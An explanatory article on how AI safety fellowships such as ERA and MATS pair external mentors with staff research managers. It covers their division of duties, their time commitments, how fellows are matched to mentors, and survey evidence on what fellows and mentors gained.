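# Pairing external mentors with in-house research managers in AI safety fellowships

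## Who does what when a fellow has both a mentor and a research manager?

An AI safety fellowship is a short research programme, usually eight to twelve weeks long, for people new to working on the risks of advanced AI. Fellows receive a stipend and usually a desk in a shared office, and are expected to produce a piece of research by the end. Kairos and Constellation, which both train people for the field, counted more than 20 research fellowships in April 2026 and expected them to take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. Most give each fellow a mentor, an experienced researcher who advises on the substance of the project and usually has a job elsewhere. MATS (2026), a nonprofit that runs one of these fellowships, drew mentors for its autumn programme from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other employers. Fellowships use outside mentors because experienced supervisors are scarce. After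 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS reported that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise others, and that each such person can take on only a few juniors before the quality drops. A fellowship that could never hire these people can still get an hour of their time each week. The mentors' employers also benefit, because the hiring signal they trust most is having worked directly with a candidate.

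A mentor who spends an hour a week with a fellow has little time to help a newcomer plan or to notice that work is falling behind schedule. Some fellowships therefore also assign a research manager (RM), a member of the programme's staff who looks after the fellow's planning, progress and wellbeing. MATS has a version of this role. There is unusually detailed information about the pairing at ERA, a programme in Cambridge, England, but nearly all of it comes from ERA's own posts, web pages and job adverts.

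### From existential risks to AI

According to ERA, Nandini Shiralkar founded the programme in 2021 while studying engineering at Cambridge. It was first called the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI). CERI (2022) offered ten weeks of summer research on reducing existential risks, which are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2023 the programme became the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) and ran for eight weeks with about 30 fellows. ERA (2023) had six RMs that summer, one each for AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change, and a miscellaneous group. The community manager also acted as RM for the on-site biosecurity fellows.

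When ERA narrowed its fellowship to AI in 2024, it cited the concentration of AI researchers in Cambridge and the careers of its former AI fellows. Two former RMs were unconvinced by the second reason. One noted that the AI fellows had been more numerous and, on average, more senior than the others, so their later success was hard to credit to the field. The decision also changed the RM's position. In 2023 each RM covered a different problem, whereas today's ERA:AI fellowship has three neighbouring streams. These are technical AI safety, AI governance (laws and institutions), and technical AI governance, which includes methods for checking how much computing power a developer uses.

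### One fellow's route through the programme

Suppose an actuary applies to ERA with the idea that insurance could make AI companies more careful. Under the current process, described in ERA's *About the Fellowship*, she first spends about two hours writing short essays. Roughly the top fifth of applicants get an interview, and the strongest of those get a second, shorter one while ERA contacts their references. If ERA admits her, she does not yet have a mentor. A programme that admits fellows and then finds them mentors is "matching-first", while one that starts with mentors and lets them pick their fellows is "mentor-first". ERA has been matching-first since at least its call for applications for the first summer under its new name (ERA, 2023).

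Her RM now helps with scoping, which means turning a broad idea into a question and a plan that fit the time available. In an account of its 2023 programme, ERA gave six questions for this, here with answers the actuary might reach:

- Who should be involved? Someone who has priced insurance against cyberattacks, and someone who tests AI systems for a living.
- What does success look like? A short brief listing the data an insurer would need before covering damage by AI agents, which at least one underwriter has read and found usable.
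- When is the project due? In the last week, with a full draft two weeks earlier.
- Where might she go for help? To the RM's contacts in insurance, and to a fellow at the next desk who studies AI agents.
- Why does the project matter? Because insurers can demand safety measures that no law yet requires.
- How should she approach it? By comparing AI with the early years of cyber insurance and interviewing five underwriters.

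The answer to the "why" question has to grow into a theory of change, an account of how the research is supposed to lead to its intended result. The actuary's might be that insurers use her list to set prices, developers who test their systems thoroughly pay less, and so developers test more. Once she writes these steps down, the weakest is easy to see, because insurers might refuse to cover AI at all. ERA's RMs found such a document helpful when a project changed course midway, since it showed which assumption had failed and where to start again. If the actuary learns in week three that insurers are excluding AI from their policies, she can return to that step and ask who could make them offer cover.

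Meanwhile the RM looks for a mentor. According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the actuary may suggest mentors and ERA will seriously consider them, but it doesn't guarantee a particular one. The RM makes the final match, taking into account the actuary's proposal, background and career goals. The search can be slow. In its call for the winter 2027 programme, ERA (2026) wrote that only a handful of mentors and organisations work on the problem. In *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, a lawyer describes waiting for a mentor at the Pivotal Fellowship in London, when Pivotal still matched fellows this way. The lawyer received the offer in December for a February start, learned that three or four promising mentors were unavailable, and found one only near the start of the programme.

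From then on the actuary has two regular meetings a week. One is an hour-long call with her mentor about the research. The other is a check-in with her RM about how she is getting on, what is blocking her, what became of last week's task, and what she will do next week. In 2023, ERA advised RMs to hold the check-in at the same time every week, send an agenda beforehand, lead the meeting and take the notes, but agree the goals jointly with the fellow. A sample agenda for week two listed, in order, pressing questions, the coming midpoint presentation, how the fellow's goals had changed since the start, open time for whatever the fellow found useful, and concrete deliverables for the following week.

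In week four, the actuary's mentor might object that cyber insurers soon had claims to price from, while AI has produced very few, and suggest she study the history of satellite insurance instead. The RM deals with that week's practical problems. Two underwriters have not replied, so the RM offers an introduction. The section she planned to write in a day took four, and she now proposes to write two more by Friday, but they agree on one. ERA's RMs encountered this kind of optimism in practice. One of their examples was a plan to use an existing piece of code from a software library, which a footnote says did not exist.

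The Pivotal fellow's account fits this division. The fellow described the weekly talks with the mentor as "absolutely central". The research manager was not an expert in liability law, but served as a sounding board on process, time and overall direction, and could tell when something seemed off track.

RMs give much of their help outside the check-in. In 2023 they read draft sections, important emails and faulty code, talked through career plans, and introduced fellows to other researchers. They also chatted with fellows about their projects over coffee, though by default only when the subject came up naturally, since some fellows wanted to be asked and others might have found being asked stressful.

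The 2023 programme had fixed milestones: an abstract with a theory of change at the end of week one, a midpoint talk in week five, and a symposium and final output in week eight. The programme now runs for ten weeks and still ends with a symposium and a written output, but its form is open. The actuary could submit a policy brief, and a technical fellow might submit code with documentation. If the actuary wants to publish, her mentor advises her on where and when. ERA offers its top fellows funded positions of six months or more to continue their work.

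### Who sets the direction?

The table sets out the two roles as ERA described them in 2023 and as ERA describes them now.

| | Mentor | Research manager |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Outside expert in the project's field | Member of ERA's staff |
| Before the fellowship, 2023 | Adjusts the project's scope | Hires fellows, advises on the proposal, helps find the mentor |
| During the fellowship, 2023 | Discusses the subject and comments on the output | Tracks progress, clears obstacles, helps mentor and fellow communicate, adds advice on the project |
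| Current programme | Gives feedback in a weekly call, points to sources, introduces collaborators, advises on publication | Makes the final match, manages the project, comments on the research where expertise overlaps |

At ERA, the mentor and the RM both shape the project's direction, and the RM also keeps it on time. The project starts from the fellow's own proposal, and the RM has usually worked on the question and its purpose before a mentor joins. The RM also chooses the mentor, and so decides whose expertise the project will draw on next. The job description for the winter 2026 programme, in ERA's *Join the Team* (2025), asked RMs to "direct, shape, and oversee" projects. Firm views on which research agendas deserve priority were welcome but not required. One of that cohort's RMs wrote in ERA's call for applications (2025) that they expected to brainstorm research questions with fellows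 and help carry out experiments.

Still, an RM at ERA has less reason to steer projects than a manager in an ordinary research organisation, who must fit each one into the employer's plans. ERA said in 2023 that its fellowship was not tied to any agenda and existed mainly to improve researchers. The mentor's influence also presumably grows once the work is under way, since most fellows in ERA's 2023 survey found substantive discussions considerably more valuable with their mentors than with their RMs.

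The gap in expertise may have narrowed since ERA's 2023 account, which assumed that managers usually lack specialist knowledge of the projects they oversee. The current FAQ describes RMs as active researchers, many of them past or prospective mentors, and an RM who works on AI is at least closer to the subject of an AI project than a generalist would be. But an RM isn't necessarily senior. The RM who wrote the winter 2026 call had been a fellow the summer before.

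### How much time each supporter gives

ERA's 2023 account gives hours for most of the research manager's tasks. Each week, the manager spent an hour meeting each fellow and half an hour preparing. Other tasks could also take up to half an hour for feedback on work, an hour for ideas and careers, an hour for unplanned conversation, and half an hour for Slack messages. This adds up to 1.5 to 4.5 hours a week per fellow, or 12 to 36 hours over the eight weeks. Before the fellowship started, the manager also spent one to three hours in meetings on the theory of change and one to two hours reading documents. Afterwards, they spent another one to two hours on the final output. The total is 15 to 43 hours per fellow.

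These ranges are rough, and the top one assumes that every task takes its maximum time every week. They exclude selecting fellows and finding a mentor, because ERA gave no figures for either, though finding a mentor may be its RMs' most laborious task. They also exclude the six or so hours each RM spent preparing the programme of events, not counting attendance.

The mentor's time is harder to estimate. In the current programme, a weekly hour-long call adds up to about ten hours over ten weeks, plus whatever time the mentor spends reading. If an RM still spends as many hours a week on each fellow as in 2023, that would come to 18 to 52 hours per fellow over ten weeks. These figures come from different years, so the comparison is only rough. The mentor and the RM each have about an hour of scheduled conversation with the fellow every week. The RM's extra time goes into preparation, work in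 the months before the programme starts, and being available.

How many fellows an RM can support depends on where in that range the RM's weekly hours per fellow fall. In 2023, about 30 fellows shared six RMs and a part-time stand-in, an average of four or five fellows per RM. Five fellows would have taken 7.5 to 22.5 hours a week. ERA's 2025 job description listed up to 15 projects per RM. At the 2023 minimum of 1.5 hours each, 15 projects would take 22.5 hours a week, more than the part-time version of the job allowed. A full-time RM would have about 2 hours 40 minutes for each. *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance*, a job board's machine-written summary of a later advert with an April 2026 deadline, gives a smaller load of five to eight projects for roughly 5 to 20 hours a week.

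ERA runs more than five programmes a year, according to its *Careers* page, so its RMs do not all work on the same fellowship. In early December 2026 ERA listed 16 RMs, of whom seven belonged to the ERA:AI fellowship and nine worked on a residency in AI security and a fellowship on AI and biosecurity. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* names 26 people and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* names 24, but both cohorts had finished by December, so the December staff list cannot reliably show how many fellows each RM had. For winter 2027, which starts on 18 January, ERA plans to admit about 30 to 35 fellows. If all seven RMs serve that cohort, which ERA does not state, each will have between four and five fellows, much as in 2023. The load would differ by stream. ERA expects 8 to 12 fellows in each stream and lists three RMs for governance, but only two each for the technical and technical governance streams,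 where an RM would have four to six fellows.

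## Why did MATS and other fellowships add research managers, and how do their versions differ?

Before MATS had research managers, it offered fellows an optional coaching service called Scholar Support. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who helped run the programme, report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that fellows could book one-to-one sessions on planning their research or career, working more productively and communicating better. The coaches also reminded fellows of their commitments and helped them get more out of meetings with their mentors, but they rarely met the mentors themselves.

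In autumn 2023, MATS's programme coordinator in London and Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who mentors for MATS, tried a different system with Perez's fellows. These fellows were in the extension phase, when selected fellows continue their projects for further months with less mentor contact. Each had a compulsory weekly check-in with the same research manager (RM), who asked about the project's progress, its main bottlenecks, any change in computing needs, and any feedback for Perez. The RM summarised the answers in a weekly report for him.

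Under Scholar Support, fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, which made shared problems hard to spot. Suppose three fellows in one group are all short of computing power, and each blames the delay on bad planning. If they had separate coaches, each coach would hear about only one late project, but a single RM would hear the same complaint three times in a week and could tell the mentor that the group needs a larger allocation. An RM can also learn what a group thinks of its mentor's methods. In the programme that followed the pilot, one mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones because of feedback fellows sent through the RM.

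Perez wrote that the notes added "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" and wished the pilot had begun sooner. MATS then made research management its main form of support for the winter 2023-24 programme, which had 63 fellows. One enthusiastic mentor is weak evidence for a change of that size, but MATS had already announced that Scholar Support would help most mentors manage their fellows' research that winter, so the pilot probably confirmed an existing plan as much as it prompted the change. Some mentors still had no research manager that winter, but in its call for summer 2026, MATS promised every fellow one.

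### The case for a second supporter

MATS's case for research managers starts with mentors' limited time. In its winter 2023-24 survey, 95% of mentors said that taking another fellow would have slowed their own projects. If someone else handles the parts of supervision that don't need deep expertise, mentors can spend their time on the research. One mentor, who was short of time, said the research manager knew what MATS expected from its written assignments and helped the fellow structure them, so the mentor could concentrate on the content.

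Every mentor who answered the question agreed that they could have provided some of the value of research management themselves, but just over half said they would probably not have spent the time. The others said they probably or almost certainly would have. For those mentors, a research manager mainly saves time, and the fellow may gain little beyond what the mentor would have given if asked.

It is debatable how much of a mentor's usual work can be done without deep expertise. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrote in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) that good research managers often don't need to be great researchers, though it was drawing on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. Cameron Holmes, who became a research manager at MATS in 2025 after ten years in technology roles in financial services, wrote in *About my Job* that asking about priorities,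 collaborators and uncertainties could often help a fellow, even without a deep technical understanding of the project.

But Holmes also warned that an RM who gives too much support and too little criticism early on can steer a fellow into running uninformative experiments. An RM needs some knowledge of the field to recognize such experiments. Several MATS RMs wrote in a recruitment post that being friendly and supportive was not enough without a technical background. Of the mentors who had an RM in winter 2023-24, 40% suggested that the RM could have more research experience. The argument is therefore strongest when the RM handles goals, deadlines and paperwork, and weaker when the RM judges the research.

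Fellows also have a reason to hide problems from their mentors. At MATS, a mentor's endorsement counts towards admission to the extension phase, and mentors may also advise outside funders, so a fellow who admits to being lost is telling someone who may later assess them. Because every fellow meets with an RM by default, fellows also avoid the embarrassment of asking for help. One mentor valued the RM's updates as a check on anything the fellow had not said directly. Another believed that, without the RM, small doubts and dissatisfactions would have come to light much later or not at all. But because the RM also updates the mentor, fellows will be candid only if they trust the RM to leave some things out. MATS originally planned to share information with the fellow's consent, and Holmes removed anything sensitive from the notes.

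Remote mentors see even less. In the last two or three weeks of the winter programme, one fellow met their remote mentor once a week for 20 to 30 minutes, mostly to report progress. An RM in the fellow's office could have passed on the report beforehand, leaving the meeting free for questions. This only helps if the RM and the fellow share an office. Five of the 63 fellows took part entirely remotely that winter, and an RM in Berkeley would have been no closer to them than a remote mentor.

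Finally, if each fellow takes less of a mentor's time, the mentor might accept more fellows. Rocket and colleagues were cautious about this claim because MATS was short of money that winter and had not given most mentors all the places they asked for, so saving those mentors time would not have brought in another fellow. Some mentors reached the maximum they had set, and two exceeded it. Only 20% said another fellow would have taken time from the fellows they already had. Rocket and colleagues expected the benefit in later, better-funded programmes.

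MATS has grown since then, apparently by adding mentors. The winter 2023-24 programme had about three fellows per mentor. For MATS's largest programme, its *Summer 2026* gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. The comparison is rough because several mentors may now share a project, and the 2026 total may count all of them. The ratio also doesn't depend only on how much time mentors have, since MATS has a say in how many fellows each one gets. The job described in its *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) includes proposing how to divide fellows among mentors and research agendas. Still, there is no evidence in these figures that RMs have allowed each mentor to take on more fellows.

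### What a research manager at MATS does

Holmes's account of the research manager's job is the most detailed, though it draws mainly on the extension phase in London in 2025, and Holmes cautioned that the main programme in Berkeley might differ. Each fellow met their research manager weekly for about 30 minutes. They discussed progress and wellbeing, looked for weaknesses in the next experiments, set goals for the following week, and worked out what the fellow needed from the next meeting with the mentor. Follow-up took about another hour per fellow, unevenly spread, and could include commenting on a draft paper or helping with a grant application or an expenses problem. Some fellows wanted little more than a brief progress check.

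For mentors, a research manager could summarise meeting notes, help fellows prepare demonstrations of their results, plan the group's milestones and run its project meetings. Holmes wanted this help to let mentors and fellows spend their time together on the research.

Holmes's hour and a half per fellow each week is the bottom of the range that ERA's RMs gave for 2023. Daniel Filan, a senior RM who contributed to MATS's recruitment post, assumed a load of about six fellows. Six fellows would take nine hours a week at Holmes's rate. RMs at MATS also have a lot of other work. Filan helped to select mentors. Holmes, who by then managed other RMs and had half as many fellows as before, spent less than half the week on direct research management. Holmes also organised events, drafted internal policies, set up a catering system and looked for new offices.

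Fellows need different things from these hours. Jeffrey Heninger, another contributor to the post, found that some wanted to discuss their research in detail, others needed help with scheduling, and others mostly needed someone to talk to about the strain of the programme. RMs vary too, and MATS's staff have used a half-serious exercise in which each RM divides 15 points among four skills. Holmes gave six to managing people, four to supervising research, three to managing projects and two to life coaching, and reported that colleagues had divided theirs very differently.

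By late 2026 MATS was recruiting with these differences in mind. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) lists four areas in which an RM might specialise:

- Theory, which includes advising on the direction of the research and on how it is supposed to have an effect.
- Engineering, which includes helping fellows write better research code.
- Management, which includes giving fellows structure and helping mentors manage people.
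- Communication, which includes helping fellows present their work to influential audiences.

An RM may also join a project's research team in a supporting role, and some have co-authored the resulting papers, as Filan did with one of his fellows. The role was much narrower in the Perez pilot, where the RM's main tasks were to ask questions and write a report.

### Choosing the mentor or the fellow first

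MATS is mentor-first, mainly because it considers mentors the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. It also depends on funders, whose enthusiasm for the mentors partly determines how many fellows MATS can afford. Mentors' selectivity varies widely, with acceptance rates ranging from 2.6% to 33% in winter 2023-24.

The mentor at MATS also has more say in choosing the project. Mentors that winter most often shaped their fellows' research, while some assigned topics or offered a list. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a formal procedure in one group, run by researchers at Anthropic. Mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows try them out for about a week before stating their preferences. From the second week, each fellow has an assigned project, and whoever pitched it becomes the primary mentor and makes the main decisions at its key milestones. So an RM at MATS, unlike one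 at ERA, doesn't have to find a mentor and has less say in what the project will be.

Pivotal has changed how it pairs fellows with mentors. When it advertised for research managers for its winter 2025 fellowship, it expected them to review proposals, help refine projects and match fellows with mentors, much as ERA's do. For the fellowship that began that June, it asked applicants to apply to named mentors instead, so that projects would be "well-scoped from the start" by researchers who had thought carefully about which contributions would be most valuable. Pivotal still offered matching, but described it as "no longer our main focus" and recommended ERA to anyone who wanted it.

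The change should also prevent late searches like the one by the lawyer at Pivotal. But it makes things harder for applicants whose ideas fall outside the mentors' interests. The actuary would have to find someone on Pivotal's list who already cared about insurance, or drop the idea. For its nine-week summer 2026 programme of about 25 fellows, Pivotal still offered weekly support from an RM with scoping, obstacles and career planning, alongside weekly meetings with an outside mentor.

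GovAI, an AI governance research organisation with a fellowship in London, settles the project last, after pairing each fellow with a supervisor. According to GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, research managers help select the fellows, recruit the supervisors and pair the two. Supervisors may be external or come from GovAI's own team. Fellows spend the first two weeks choosing a project with advice from their supervisor and research manager, and the next ten weeks working on it. This lets them get a supervisor's advice before they commit to a project, but it takes up a sixth of the programme. Fellows on GovAI's track for work other than traditional research have a narrower choice, because GovAI or its partner organisations pitch the projects (*UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*).

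### How much each research manager takes on

GovAI gives each RM 10 to 15 fellows, about twice Filan's figure for MATS. If every fellow took the hour and a half a week that Holmes described, an RM would spend 15 to 22.5 hours a week on fellows, on top of running seminars and events. The load is more manageable because GovAI's supervisors are primarily responsible for feedback on the work. The RM mainly makes sure that goals and timelines are clear and supports the project and the job search. Although RMs also comment on plans and drafts, GovAI prefers research experience but does not require it.

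MARS, a part-time programme run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), assigns research managers to teams. According to CAISH's *MARS 2.0*, volunteers in early 2025 spent a week together in Cambridge, then worked remotely for about eight hours a week and met weekly with their mentors and research managers. Applicants apply to individual mentors, and CAISH's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application* warns that each of these applications may take up to two hours. For the fifth round, CAISH advertised more than 20 projects, some with named mentors.

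One RM looked after six MARS groups in the winter of 2025-26. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, by the same RM, describes a typical fellowship group as one mentor with three or four fellows. Six groups of that size would have 18 to 24 fellows, more than even GovAI gives an RM, though each fellow works only about a fifth of a full-time week. Team meetings save the RM time and show how the members work together, but they are a worse place to raise a private difficulty, because a struggling fellow must either do so in front of teammates or approach the RM separately.

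The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which runs a fellowship in Cambridge, Massachusetts, sets the firmest limit on the RM's role in the research. In its job advert, *Research Manager, AI Safety*, CBAI tells applicants that they "won't set research directions or objectives", because those belong to mentors and fellows. RMs still help fellows debug their research, develop methods, and collect and analyse data, and in some cases they can be co-authors if the mentor and fellow agree. About 70% of the job is research management and 30% is running the programme.

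| Programme | Selection | Who chooses the project | Fellows per RM, or cohort size | RM's part in the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | Matching-first | Fellow proposes, RM and mentor help shape it | 4 or 5 per RM in 2023; up to 15 projects in a 2025 advert | Helps direct projects |
| MATS | Mentor-first | Usually shaped by the mentor, sometimes assigned | About 6 per RM | Varies by specialism, occasional co-author |
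| Pivotal | Mentor-first since mid-2025, some matching | Fellow applies to a mentor's area of research | Cohort of about 25 | Helps with scoping |
| GovAI, UK | Matching-first | Fellow, with advice, in the first two weeks | 10 to 15 per RM | Comments on plans and drafts; supervisor gives the main feedback |
| CBAI | RMs help review and interview applicants | Mentor and fellow | Cohort of up to 15 in spring 2026 | Helps with methods and analysis, does not set direction |
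| MARS | Mentor-first | Fellow applies to a mentor's project | 6 groups for one RM in 2025-26 | Supports teams in weekly meetings |

The order of selection does not determine how involved an RM is in the research. ERA and GovAI are both matching-first, but ERA's RMs help direct projects while GovAI leaves most of the feedback to supervisors. MATS starts with mentors, and some of its RMs still become co-authors. The RM's role also depends on what the fellows need. The PIBBSS Fellowship brings people from other disciplines into AI safety, and many arrive without a fixed project and develop one with their mentor. Principles of Intelligence's *Research Manager* therefore calls for someone who can nurture half-formed ideas, criticise them strongly, and judge which of the two a fellow needs. The RM, who will work on the winter 2026-27 programme in Cape Town with about 24 fellows, must also know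 enough machine learning to support technical projects.

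## How much do fellows and mentors say they gain?

The most detailed figures come from a survey of fellows and mentors that Rocket and colleagues ran at the end of MATS's winter 2023-24 programme. Of the 63 fellows, 56 answered, and 92% of those had met a research manager at least once. About 15 mentors appear to have answered, based on dividing the mentors' totals by their averages.

These older results describe the research manager (RM) role in its first full season, before MATS began recruiting RMs for particular specialisms. By MATS's Summer 2025 program, RMs were meeting weekly with most fellows and most mentors. The winter survey is still the main evidence, though, because no later survey covers the same questions in as much detail.

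### What fellows reported

MATS asked fellows how likely they were to recommend research management to future fellows, and the average answer was 7.9 out of 10. From the same answers, Rocket and colleagues calculated a net promoter score, a measure of customer satisfaction equal to the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or lower. It can range from -100 to +100. Research management scored +23, while MATS as a whole scored +74 with an average of 9.2.

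The subtraction helps correct for people's generosity on ten-point scales. Rocket, Gil and colleagues, writing about the previous summer's programme, report a respectable-looking average rating of 6.8 for a preparatory course whose net promoter score was -18. By that standard, 7.9 is good but not outstanding.

MATS asked fellows how large a grant would have been as valuable to them as all their one-to-one meetings with their RM. MATS took the question from Lynette Bye, a coach who had used it in a 2020 review of her own work. The median answer was $1,000 and the mean was $1,711. Fellows that winter received a stipend of $30 an hour, so $1,000 is about 33 hours' pay, or a twelfth of the stipend for ten full-time weeks.

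The mean is well above the median on every measure in money or hours. Suppose five fellows answer $0, $500, $1,000, $1,500 and $5,500. The median is $1,000, but the mean is $1,700 because answers can't go below zero and have no upper limit. The median better reflects what a typical fellow gained. The mean is useful for estimating the total value of the service, but that estimate depends on the highest answers being accurate.

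Fellows also estimated how many extra productive hours they had gained from the meetings over the ten weeks. The median was 10 hours, or one a week, and the mean was 21. Fellows had to decide whether to subtract the time they spent in the meetings, which would total five hours at the half-hour a week that Holmes later described.

Fellows estimated that research management increased how much they accomplished by a median of 10% and a mean of 14%. Rocket and colleagues regarded this as practically the same question as the one about hours, but the two sets of answers are far apart. Over ten weeks at 40 hours a week, 10% is 40 hours, four times the median gain in productive hours. Both answers could be right if RMs mostly improved the hours fellows were already working, for instance by talking them out of an experiment that would have taught them nothing. Many fellows may also have picked a round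 number. I would treat both figures as only rough indications of size.

Fellows rated how much of the programme's value each part had added. The median rating was "small" for research management and "significant" for both mentorship and the office. One fellow who chose "small" wished they had had a research manager during their PhD, so the rating was not necessarily a complaint. But an experienced researcher working alone found the meetings of little use beyond some help with a compulsory research plan. One fellow credited their research manager with resolving serious problems within their group, and another with keeping them from burning out further. The gap between mean and median would arise if research management mattered a great deal to a few fellows and moderately to most.

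### What mentors reported

Mentors rated research management 7.7 out of 10 on average and gave it a net promoter score of +7, which with about 15 mentors means one more promoter than detractor. Their median grant equivalent was $3,000 and the mean was $5,900. They reported a median of 4 extra productive hours and a mean of 8.9, and thought they had accomplished a median of 10% more and a mean of 12% more.

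Rocket and colleagues suggested that mentors named larger sums because they earn more than fellows or value their productivity more highly. A simpler reason is that mentors that winter had about three fellows each and were presumably pricing the RM's work with all of them. The median mentor's $3,000, divided by three, equals the $1,000 that the median fellow named.

Among people who reported any extra hours, mentors' valuations averaged $690 per hour gained and fellows' averaged $160, more than five times the stipend. Some people reported no extra hours but still named a positive sum. They were probably valuing things other than time, such as advice, reassurance or, for mentors, better information about their fellows.

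MATS also asked mentors to rate the value of the time they spent with their RM. A 5 meant it was about as valuable as whatever they would otherwise have done, and a 10 meant it was at least ten times as valuable. The average was 7.3. All but one mentor wanted to keep the same RM in future, and the other wanted to try a different one. This is more favorable than a net promoter score of +7 suggests, but mentors can want to keep a free service without being eager to recommend it.

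Forty percent of mentors, which would be about six people, suggested that their RM could have more research experience. In response, MATS planned to hire three or four more RMs for summer 2024 and to make research experience a key factor in choosing them.

### Could the mentor have done it instead?

A research manager adds little if the mentor would have given the same help on request. MATS therefore asked fellows how much of their research manager's value their mentor could have provided with the same amount of extra time, and whether the mentor would have agreed to spend it. Only 7% of fellows, about four people, thought their mentor probably or certainly would have spent the time and been more helpful than the research manager.

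Rocket and colleagues counted these as cases where research management reduced the value fellows received. That assumes having a research manager stopped the mentor from helping, even though a fellow with a research manager can still ask the mentor for more time. But the 7% also leaves out fellows whose mentors would have done the job equally well.

The mentors' own answers suggest a larger group of this kind. When asked whether they would have spent the time, 57% said "probably not", 36% said "probably yes" and 7% said "almost certainly yes". These percentages are consistent with eight, five and one of 14 mentors.

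Fellows could only guess whether their mentors would have given them more time, but their guesses may have been fairly accurate. In summer 2023, 55% of the fellows who answered thought their mentors probably or definitely would not have, close to the 57% of mentors who said the same about themselves that winter. The two surveys covered mostly different people, so the match may be a coincidence.

A fellow without an RM might also have talked through a stalled project with someone other than a mentor, such as the person at the next desk or an optional coach. The questions about mentors don't measure how much of the benefit the fellow would still have gotten that way.

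### Did research managers do better than optional coaches?

MATS had asked fellows several of the same questions about Scholar Support, the optional coaching it offered in summer 2023. Of the 60 fellows, 49 booked at least one session, and ten used half of the coaching hours.

| Measure | Scholar Support, fellows, summer 2023 | Research management, fellows, winter 2023-24 | Research management, mentors, winter 2023-24 |
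|---|---|---|---|
| Length of research phase | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Likelihood to recommend | 7.9/10 | 7.9/10 | 7.7/10 |
| Net promoter score | +28 | +23 | +7 |
| Grant equivalent, median | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Grant equivalent, mean | $3,705 | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Extra productive hours, median | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Extra productive hours, mean | 22 | 21 | 8.9 |

Fellows' ratings barely changed per week. The median fellow gained one productive hour per week in both programmes, and the median grant equivalent rose only from about $94 to $100 per week. The winter medians are higher in total mostly because the winter programme was two weeks longer.

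A few high answers account for most of the large fall in the mean grant equivalent. One summer fellow answered $40,000 and confirmed it was not a typo, citing help with choosing a project, career advice and support during difficulties. Judging by the totals, about 30 fellows answered the question about hours. If the same number put a dollar value on the coaching, removing that one answer would lower the mean from $3,705 to about $2,450.

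The summer and winter ratings are equal, but the services may not have been equally good. The summer figures come from fellows who had chosen to book a session, and people who seek out coaching are more likely to value it. In winter, meetings were the default, and the total and mean imply that all 56 respondents put a price on them, apparently including the few who had never met an RM. Getting the same rating from a less willing group could be a sign of improvement. But the winter fellows were also slightly happier with MATS in general, rating it 9.2 against 8.9 in summer, so they may have been easier to please.

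Some less personal measures barely changed either. Graders, mostly former fellows, gave the summer's research plans an average of 74 out of 100 and the winter's a median of 76. Talks at the closing symposium averaged 86 both times. These marks are coarse, and some summer fellows neglected their plans because they didn't need a good grade. A 10% improvement in the research could easily go undetected, but there is no sign of a dramatic one.

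Research management's clearest addition was help for mentors, whom Scholar Support had hardly reached because its coaches kept what fellows told them confidential. In winter, about 15 mentors valued research management at a combined $88,000, nearly as much as the $95,810 total from all 56 fellows. If those answers are even roughly right, about half of the stated value went to mentors.

### Research managers beside mentors and peers

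In 2024, MATS surveyed participants in its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 72% said mentorship was a significant part or the most valuable part of the programme's value to them, and 82% said the same of the other fellows in their cohort. Few respondents could have compared either with having a research manager, because MATS only piloted that role after the main phase of the fourth programme.

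Among the winter 2023-24 fellows, 38% chose mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the rest chose their peers. Research management ranked well behind both, and the median fellow attributed a "small" portion of the programme's value to it. This is unsurprising for a half-hour weekly meeting, and it doesn't show whether the meeting was worthwhile.

According to an unsigned analysis of a survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 of 123 former MATS fellows credited the programme's effect on their careers to better research or technical skills, 24 to professional connections and 21 to a reference from their mentor. Only 13 mentioned one-to-one support from MATS staff. That category is broader than research management, and some respondents had attended before RMs existed. Fellows might also remember a mentor's reference more easily than who persuaded them, two years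 earlier, to drop a failing experiment. In a wider analysis of how it selects fellows, MATS (2026) warned that the survey attracted mostly engaged and successful alumni.

### What the surveys cannot show

Later reports do little to isolate the RM's effect. MATS's account of the spring 2024 extension phase includes warm comments about RMs but no scores for them. The 2026 analysis covers five cohorts and includes mentors' evaluations and publication records, but it examines which applicants do well, not which kinds of support help them. Mentors in that analysis scored each fellow on several qualities, yet a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation. If people rate RMs in the same way, the winter survey's many measures in points, dollars and hours may all reflect one general opinion.

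ERA has published less. In 2023 it listed an impact evaluation among the posts it planned to write about that year's fellowship. In the last post of the series, ERA wrote that it was conducting the evaluation in-house and "might" publish it. No published version seems to exist. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* has twelve testimonials. Two mention a research manager, both alongside other people who helped. ERA cautioned in 2023 that its success stories were not a representative sample.

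Self-reports show that most fellows and mentors liked having an RM, that a minority got a great deal out of it, and that very few thought they would have been better off relying on their mentor. They are poor evidence of how much research the RMs added, because nobody can observe how the fellowship would have gone without an RM. A fellow who had a good ten weeks may credit the RM with progress they would have made anyway.

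The setting probably pushed the answers up as well. Fellows were rating people they had been meeting for weeks, and the ratings went to MATS, which also decided who could stay for the extension phase. MATS could evidently trace at least some answers to individuals, since its staff checked the $40,000 figure with the fellow who gave it. All this made it awkward to call someone's job a waste of time, even for fellows who weren't consciously weighing the consequences.

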